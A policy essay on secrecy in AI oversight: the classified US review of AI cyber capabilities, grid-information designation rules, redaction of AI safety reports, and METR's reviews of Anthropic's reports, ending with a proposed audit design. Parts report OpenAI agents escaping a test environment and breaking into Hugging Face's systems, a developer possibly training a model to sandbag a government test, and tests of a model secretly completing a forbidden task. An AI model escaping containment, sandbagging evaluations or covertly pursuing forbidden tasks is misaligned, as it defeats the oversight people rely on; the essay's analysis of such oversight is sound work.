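These accounts come largely from unnamed people, and outsiders can't check them against the text. Even the timing of the review is uncertain. In the order, the 30 days run back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", but in most press reports they run back from its public release, which could be weeks later.

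#### What is classified and what is merely unpublished

Press reports often describe the whole scheme as secret, but its parts have different legal positions:

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| The executive order | Published |
| The process for measuring cyber capabilities | Classified, in the order's own words |
| The threshold for a covered model | Classified according to press reports, though the order is less explicit |
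| Assessments of particular models | Not public; officials may share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| The voluntary framework | Unclassified, as the White House official's remark implies, but unpublished |
| The choice of trusted partners | Unpublished; nothing in the order classifies it |

It is unclear whether the threshold is classified. Both Axios and Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, report that it is. In the order, "classified" describes the benchmarking process, and the same sentence then directs officials to determine the threshold. Officials may well have classified both, but the order doesn't clearly require them to classify the threshold.

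An agency can't use the freedom-of-information exemption for classified records to withhold an unclassified framework. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (June 2026), Hickok wrote that nobody would be able to get the benchmarking criteria or the results through freedom-of-information requests. She is probably right, but the framework itself is easier to pursue.

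Protect Democracy requested the framework's complete text on 7 August, then sued four agencies on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). TechRadar reported that the injunction would stop the agencies from withholding records that aren't classified, so the benchmark could stay secret even if the group won. The suit has so far produced the 132 pages mentioned earlier, but not the key documents.

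In a letter dated 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a policy nonprofit, and its allies also urged the president directly to release the framework. Semafor reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology co-led the letter. The administration still hadn't released the text by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers. The administration appears not to have released it by early December either.

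A separate, voluntary accord on AI safety, which six companies signed in September, has moved faster. Officials met the signers on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. The accord concerns the companies' own controls and doesn't show outsiders how the government tests a model.

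#### The case for secrecy

Hickok opposes the order's approach, but she gives a good reason for classifying the benchmark. An adversary who saw it could work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. According to a column in Semafor, early access to new models could also help the government with cyberattacks and defence, and the government would want to keep what it learned private.

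Developers might also adapt to a test they had seen. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, installing software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. A developer could similarly train a model to do badly on the tasks in the government's test while leaving its wider abilities intact.

All these arguments support hiding the test tasks, detailed results and transcripts, but they give much less support to hiding the framework. Most of its reported contents resemble the policy statements that the rule for the electricity grid exempts. A thief gains little from knowing that a company must log access to a model, and officials could redact any passage that described a particular facility or security system.

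The White House hasn't given a fuller explanation. Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the reason might be national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else. The Semafor column suggests that the science is simply too immature for there to be much to hide. If so, publishing the framework would embarrass the officials who designed the review but wouldn't help an attacker.

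#### Judging an unseen test

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation said the framework, which it called a rulebook for protecting the public, can't work if only technology companies know what is in it. If officials announce only that a model has passed, outsiders can't tell how thoroughly they tested it.

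Critics often compare AI with cars. The US government crashes cars with dummies inside and shares the data with the public, as the Associated Press pointed out in its report on the government's AI testing centre. The comparison is a good argument for publishing the rules of a test and the overall result, but a weaker one for publishing the details, because crash data are of little use to someone trying to cause a crash, whereas a transcript of a successful cyberattack could help someone repeat it.

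Companies outside the meetings complain that they can't tell whether the government would want to review their next model. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source developers also feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Publishing the general threshold and the terms of participation would address the uncertainty without revealing any test tasks, though it would probably do less about customers' preferences.

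De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes dividing the material along these lines and cites export control as a precedent. For decades, the government published the encryption key length, in bits, at which its rules applied, but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could check its product's key length to see whether the rules applied. For AI, De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or general capabilities, followed by classified tests.

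A screen based on computing power would soon go out of date, but it only has to warn a developer that a review is likely. If the screen flags a harmless model, the classified tests can clear that model. Missing a dangerous small model is more serious, so officials would need to update the screen often and keep the option of reviewing models that fall below its threshold.

If the threshold is public, developers might also try to stay just under it to avoid review. They would not need to in a voluntary scheme, where they could decline the review, but the June export order against Anthropic may have convinced companies that declining is risky. If so, they have more reason to game the threshold, and the government has less justification for keeping secret the rules that companies feel obliged to follow.

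## Who checks that the right information was designated

A published rule lets a company find out what it must protect, but it doesn't show anyone else whether the company protected the right things. Suppose a grid company's written procedure requires staff to designate every file with "diagram" in its name. An auditor can read the procedure to confirm that an identification method exists, and check that a few dozen of those files are labelled to confirm that staff use it. To find out whether the method identifies the right files, the auditor also has to open files that nobody labelled. If one of them is a spreadsheet called "notes" that lists the passwords for every substation, the company fails this third check even though it passed the first two.

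Checking results takes much more work than checking procedures, because the auditor has to repeat the company's judgement instead of confirming that someone made it. It takes the most work under an attack-based test, because the auditor has to imagine the attack himself, and if he disagrees with the company, it isn't obvious who is right.

### How auditors examine a grid company

Mejia explains that the grid's information standard, CIP-011-3, treats identifying protected grid information (BCSI) and protecting it as separate duties. For identification, auditors check that the company has documented a method and put it into practice. Acceptable evidence includes the written method, labels on documents, training material that teaches staff to recognise BCSI, or a list of where the company stores it.

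These examples are not requirements. The consultant Tom Alrich notes in Energy Central's *Here's what I think the three “BCSI requirements” mean* that auditors can't audit against them, though companies pay close attention to them.

NERC's January 2026 evidence guide describes how an audit proceeds:

1. The company fills in a set of tables and hands over its programmes and procedures. One of the tables covers BCSI.
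2. The auditors choose a sample of rows from the tables.
3. The company supplies detailed evidence of how it applied the standard to the items in the sample.

The BCSI table has one row for each "grouping" of information, not for each document. The guide's sample entry is "SharePoint1", which looks like the name of a shared site. The company describes each grouping and how it is protected, and states whether the information is on paper or electronic, whether the company stores it on its own premises, and whether the grouping changed during the audit period. The sample description mentions only access lists and physical keys. The table has no column for why the company designated the information.

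An auditor who picks SharePoint1 can check who has access to it. He might also read some of the documents and notice that half of them, such as canteen menus, don't need protection. But he can't pick a site that the company left out of the table, so the sample will never include a password spreadsheet stored on an engineer's laptop.

Auditors go further with devices than with information. In one request, explained in the guide's last chapter, they ask about devices that the company considered protecting but left out. The company may explain its reasoning, and the auditors may follow up on particular devices. The chapter's four other requests don't cover information that the company considered and left out. This may be partly because a company can list every device in a substation but not every email that mentions one.

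An auditor could still find some omissions with little effort. Companies submit network diagrams and device lists as evidence for other standards, so the auditor could ask where each one came from and check whether the BCSI table lists that location. The guide doesn't describe this check, but it doesn't seem to prevent it.

Alrich has heard of no company cited under the current BCSI requirements. This is one consultant's impression, and it could mean that companies comply or that auditors rarely find fault. His history of the rules makes the second explanation plausible. Until 2024, he writes, companies could not keep BCSI in the cloud without violating the standard as worded, yet customers of one popular online product did so and kept passing their audits. Alrich didn't object, because the standard's drafters never meant to ban cloud storage. The auditors may also have had good reason to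 pass these customers, but the absence of citations is still weak evidence that companies identify the right information.

### Checks on government designations

Government secrecy rules are subject to more kinds of check, but most of those also start from information that somebody has already designated.

| Information | Does a method exist? | Do people use it? | Are the results right? |
|---|---|---|---|
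| Grid information (BCSI) | Auditors check | Auditors check a sample | No routine check of what the company left out |
| Energy infrastructure information (CEII) | FERC's rule provides one | A FERC official evaluates a claim before designating | Mainly when somebody requests a document or appeals |
| Transport security information | Regulations list the categories | Occasional outside reviews | Occasional outside reviews and lawsuits |
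| Classified information | Executive order and agency guides | Agencies inspect themselves | Agencies re-examine samples of classified documents; a panel hears appeals |
| Unclassified defence information held by contractors | Largely the government's job | Assessors concentrate on protection | Not usually |

The deadlines for CEII appeals are fairly short. Under the rule as it stood in April 2020, if FERC refuses to release a document or change a designation, the requester has 20 business days to appeal to its General Counsel. The General Counsel normally has another 20 business days to decide, and the requester can go to court only after that.

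Companies have stronger procedural rights than requesters. FERC must give a company at least five business days' notice before releasing a document marked as CEII, and must answer the company's objections. The public gets no such notice when a company marks too much. The five-year limit on designations does not force a review either, because a document stays non-public after the limit passes.

Appeals also can't correct a failure to designate. FERC treats an unmarked document as CEII only if someone has properly designated it. If an engineer forgets to mark a dangerous drawing and no one designates it, the drawing isn't protected as CEII, and an attacker who finds it has no reason to appeal.

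Outside reviewers have found problems with how the Transportation Security Administration designates Sensitive Security Information. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the agency had no guidance beyond its regulations on what qualified, and didn't monitor how staff applied the label. In 2014, investigators for a committee of the House of Representatives found that the agency had withheld some information against the advice of its own specialist office, and had released other information that the office wanted to protect. The investigators could identify these errors because two groups had judged the same material and left a record of their disagreement.

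The rules for classified information come closest to requiring a check that the right information was designated. Executive Order 13526 requires agencies to review representative samples of their classification decisions and lets officials correct the mistakes they find. But the samples include only classified documents, so agencies will mostly find overclassification. An interagency panel also hears appeals, and has released at least part of most of the documents it has reviewed. This suggests that overclassification is common, but people presumably appeal when they think officials were wrong to withhold a document, so the panel's record can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

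Defence contractors face the most demanding inspections of how they protect information. At the second level of the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a contractor must meet 110 security requirements, covering areas such as passwords, encryption and incident response. The government is supposed to tell the contractor which information needs protecting, and the contractor works out which of its systems hold it. If the contractor overlooks a system, the assessors may never examine it.

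### The grid analysis that leaked in 2014

In April 2013 gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation in California and disabled 17 transformers. FERC staff then modelled which substations' loss would harm the country most. In March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported their main result, that attackers could black out most of the country on a hot summer day by disabling nine of its roughly 55,000 substations. The newspaper didn't publish the list of critical sites.

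The Department of Energy's inspector general, who also oversees FERC, investigated. In an alert that April, he reported that at least one staff presentation should have been classified when it was created. Staff may also have shown the material to government and industry officials in places that weren't approved for classified information. A fuller report in 2015 found that FERC staff had handled and shared such analyses inconsistently.

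Stronger safeguards would have helped only a little, because the first mistake was failing to recognise that the presentation should be classified. Staff can follow every rule for the wrong label and still show a presentation to people who shouldn't see it. This one was also hard to recognise as sensitive from its inputs, because engineers can model a grid from ordinary technical data, and the dangerous part was the short list that the model produced.

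The inspector general found the error because the leak had drawn attention to the analysis. His finding shows that FERC could miss something very sensitive, but not how often it did. To estimate that, he would have needed a sample of presentations that had never leaked.

### What AI laws let developers remove

AI developers now have legal duties to publish safety documents, but they may remove parts of them. California and New York have laws on this, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can sign.

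| Text | Permitted grounds | Duty to explain | The full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other law | The developer describes the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the reason allows | The developer keeps it for five years |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | Public safety, trade secrets, employee or customer privacy, and information that other laws control or keep confidential | No explicit duty | The developer keeps it while the model is in use and for five years afterwards; state officials may see it on request |
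| The EU code of practice | Keeping safety and security measures effective, and protecting sensitive commercial information | No explicit duty | The EU's AI Office receives it |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely, so the clause that takes effect in January 2027 should look more like the first row than the second.

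California's standard is stricter than FERC's "could be useful" standard, because a redaction must be *necessary* to protect one of the listed interests. But the developer makes that judgement, and because trade secrets are one of those interests, it can redact a training method without showing that anyone could do harm with it.

The duty to explain helps a reader distinguish the two kinds of reason only if the explanation is accurate. Checking that requires the full text, which SB 53 doesn't require developers to send to anyone routinely. They must keep it, so an investigator could presumably obtain it later. In Europe, a regulator has the full version from the start and can compare it with the published one, although the code doesn't require the regulator to report what it finds.

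Illinois may provide a regular check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the state's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. An auditor could interpret the task narrowly and only confirm that the developer published a framework, or could ask to see everything the developer removed from the published version.

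### METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic has already let an outsider compare redacted and full versions of its reports. The first case was a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own could contribute to a catastrophe. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators judged the redactions by four criteria:

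- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much;
- whether its stated reasons were right;
- whether it had balanced its own legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency;
- whether anything it removed was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had made fairly small cuts, mostly about how it trains models, filters data and changes its models between generations. It marked every cut in place, and METR confirmed this publicly, so readers had some assurance that the unmarked passages were complete.

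METR asked for one change because its confidence that the model Claude Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than a predecessor depended partly on redacted information. Anthropic added a summary stating that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computation used in training, but didn't publish the estimate. METR thought this was appropriate, though readers still have to rely on METR for that step in the argument.

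METR published the second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on 12 March 2026. It covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the review, Anthropic redacted five passages this time, attributing four of the cuts to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR agreed that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without greatly improving public understanding. It accepted the four intellectual property labels, although one of those passages contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. It would have changed only the safety label, to mention operational security as well. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm.

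Only one of the five redactions had a stated reason connected with attackers. This is a small sample from one company, but it suggests that an audit limited to security grounds would miss most of what a developer removes.

#### Information that was never in the report

METR checked the passages that Anthropic had cut, but didn't review whether Anthropic should have included other things it told METR privately, some of which mattered. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the environments. Staff had then checked those by hand, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems with a test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a forbidden task. The model had probably done worse on that test than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less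 worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

Readers can see a redaction and ask about it, but nothing in the report shows them when the company has left a fact out. Readers learned about the failed scans because METR mentioned them in its review.

The third review shows the same problem more clearly. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model met its threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the statement. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on redactions in this report, so a reviewer who looked only at redactions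 would have missed the error.

Anthropic could also redact sensitive information from METR's review under a non-disclosure agreement, and during the pilot it could veto publication. It made no redactions, and METR (2026) published the review on 8 May. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if a veto had blocked it. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

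Anthropic has since widened the group that can object. It gave the redacted text of its report on the Mythos Preview model to an internal team that tests its safety arguments and to its technical employees more broadly. It also planned to show the text to some external reviewers and to ask all the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. Employees are well placed to notice a misleading redaction, though they may be reluctant to criticise their employer. The company still largely decides when outsiders look. The commentator Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its shareholders, could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't.

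### Evaluators who work inside the company

An evaluator who works in the developer's office can look beyond the documents the developer chose to send. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, proposes giving outside evaluators about the same access as employees who do similar safety work. They could inspect systems, read internal records, interview staff and compare what they find. For example, an engineer might mention a failed test that appears in no report. The developer could refuse a request for more information only for a specific reason, which it would have to tell the evaluator.

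The first such assessments left developers considerable control over publication. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access some of the infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, though the evaluators described how significant the redactions were.

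METR also wrote a broader report on risks at four developers, and had the right to publish it without their approval. METR noted that it had removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Readers can't ask about omissions they don't know about, so this approach gave less assurance than the marked cuts in Anthropic's pilot report, even though METR had more freedom to publish.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for "narrowly defined redaction rights". It cites a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under which a company could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to a third party. The company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

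"Commercially sensitive" is still a broad ground for removing information. Almost any serious safety failure could cost a developer customers, so a company could try to describe an embarrassing finding as commercially sensitive. The evaluator's statement about materiality is probably the better protection, because readers can learn from it that something important is missing even when the company gets the finding removed.

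The paper also discusses exit clauses, which would let a developer block a whole report while still disclosing that the assessment took place. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would make it nearly pointless to keep redaction rights narrow, since a company that couldn't remove one bad finding could suppress the entire report. The paper recommends guaranteeing that developers cannot block publication.

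None of this is an audit of whether the developer designated the right information. The paper recommends that evaluators examine how a developer monitors its agents, restricts what they can do, and keeps its models aligned with human intentions. An evaluator with the access needed for that work could also test whether the developer had protected the right information, if their agreement covered it.

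### What a full audit would need

No regime or review described so far carries out all three checks in full. The design proposed below combines parts of these regimes and reviews.

The auditor would need a sample of designated items and a sample of undesignated items. The undesignated items should come from an index of the developer's files or from the developer's published documents, not from a list the developer made for the audit. In a published safety report, each paragraph could count as an item.

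A second team would then classify both samples without knowing the first team's decisions, because a person who sees a passage marked "public safety" will tend to look for a danger that justifies the mark. METR's reviewers saw both Anthropic's redactions and its reasons, which was appropriate for judging the reasons but less suitable for measuring error rates.

Both teams would have to work from the same description of the attacker and the information already available to him. Otherwise one team might imagine a foreign intelligence service and the other a lone criminal, and they would disagree without either having made a mistake. The second team should also see the developer's other publications, or it will miss items that are dangerous only in combination.

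#### Measuring agreement

Suppose the teams classify 100 paragraphs, with these invented results:

| | Second team withholds | Second team publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **First team withholds** | 15 | 5 |
| **First team publishes** | 10 | 70 |

The two teams agree on 85 of the 100 paragraphs. The first team withheld 20 per cent of the paragraphs and the second withheld 25 per cent. If each had chosen that many at random, they would still have agreed on about 65, mostly because both publish most paragraphs. The useful measure is how much they improved on that chance level, which is about 20 paragraphs out of a possible 35, or a little over half.

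The 15 disagreements don't show which team was right. A third person would have to hear both arguments and decide, preferably without knowing which team made which. If reasonable experts keep disagreeing about one kind of information, the rule may be at fault, and the developer might do better to put that kind on a list.

#### Two error rates

The auditor should report missed items and needlessly protected items separately. In another invented example, a developer has 1,000 documents, 100 of which would help an attacker. It designates 80 of those and 40 harmless ones.

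- Under-designation: it missed 20 of the 100 dangerous documents, or 20 per cent.
- Over-designation: it withheld 40 of the 900 harmless documents, or about 4 per cent.

A single accuracy score would hide the more serious problem. The developer made the right decision on 94 per cent of the documents, but a developer that protected nothing would have scored 90 per cent, because only 100 of the 1,000 documents needed protection.

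Missed documents are also hard to find by sampling, because they are scattered among many harmless ones. Here the undesignated pile holds 880 documents, 20 of them dangerous. An auditor who read 100 at random would expect to find about two and have a 9 per cent chance of finding none. In a much larger pile, he would have to read about 300 without finding a dangerous one before he could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 were dangerous. He could improve his chances by sampling more heavily where dangerous material is likely, such as the biology team's folders, as long as he allowed for this when calculating the rate.

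Even a low error rate may be too high for the most dangerous material. If one transcript in 10,000 contains usable instructions for a pathogen, a random sample will almost certainly miss it. A category control would be safer for that kind of document, with releases only after review.

#### Cost, and what to publish

At 20 minutes a document, one person would need a little over three working weeks to classify 400 documents. METR's researcher spent about that long at Anthropic testing its monitoring systems, so the reading is feasible. Finding people who understand both the attacks and the company's systems will probably be harder, especially if they must have had no part in the original decisions.

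The auditor could publish both error rates, the sample sizes and how he chose the samples. He shouldn't publish the list of missed items until the developer has protected them, because an attacker could use it as a guide. Even a private list carries some risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on how hackers breached its systems. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise against recording its mistakes in writing, unless a law required the audit and protected the auditor's working papers.
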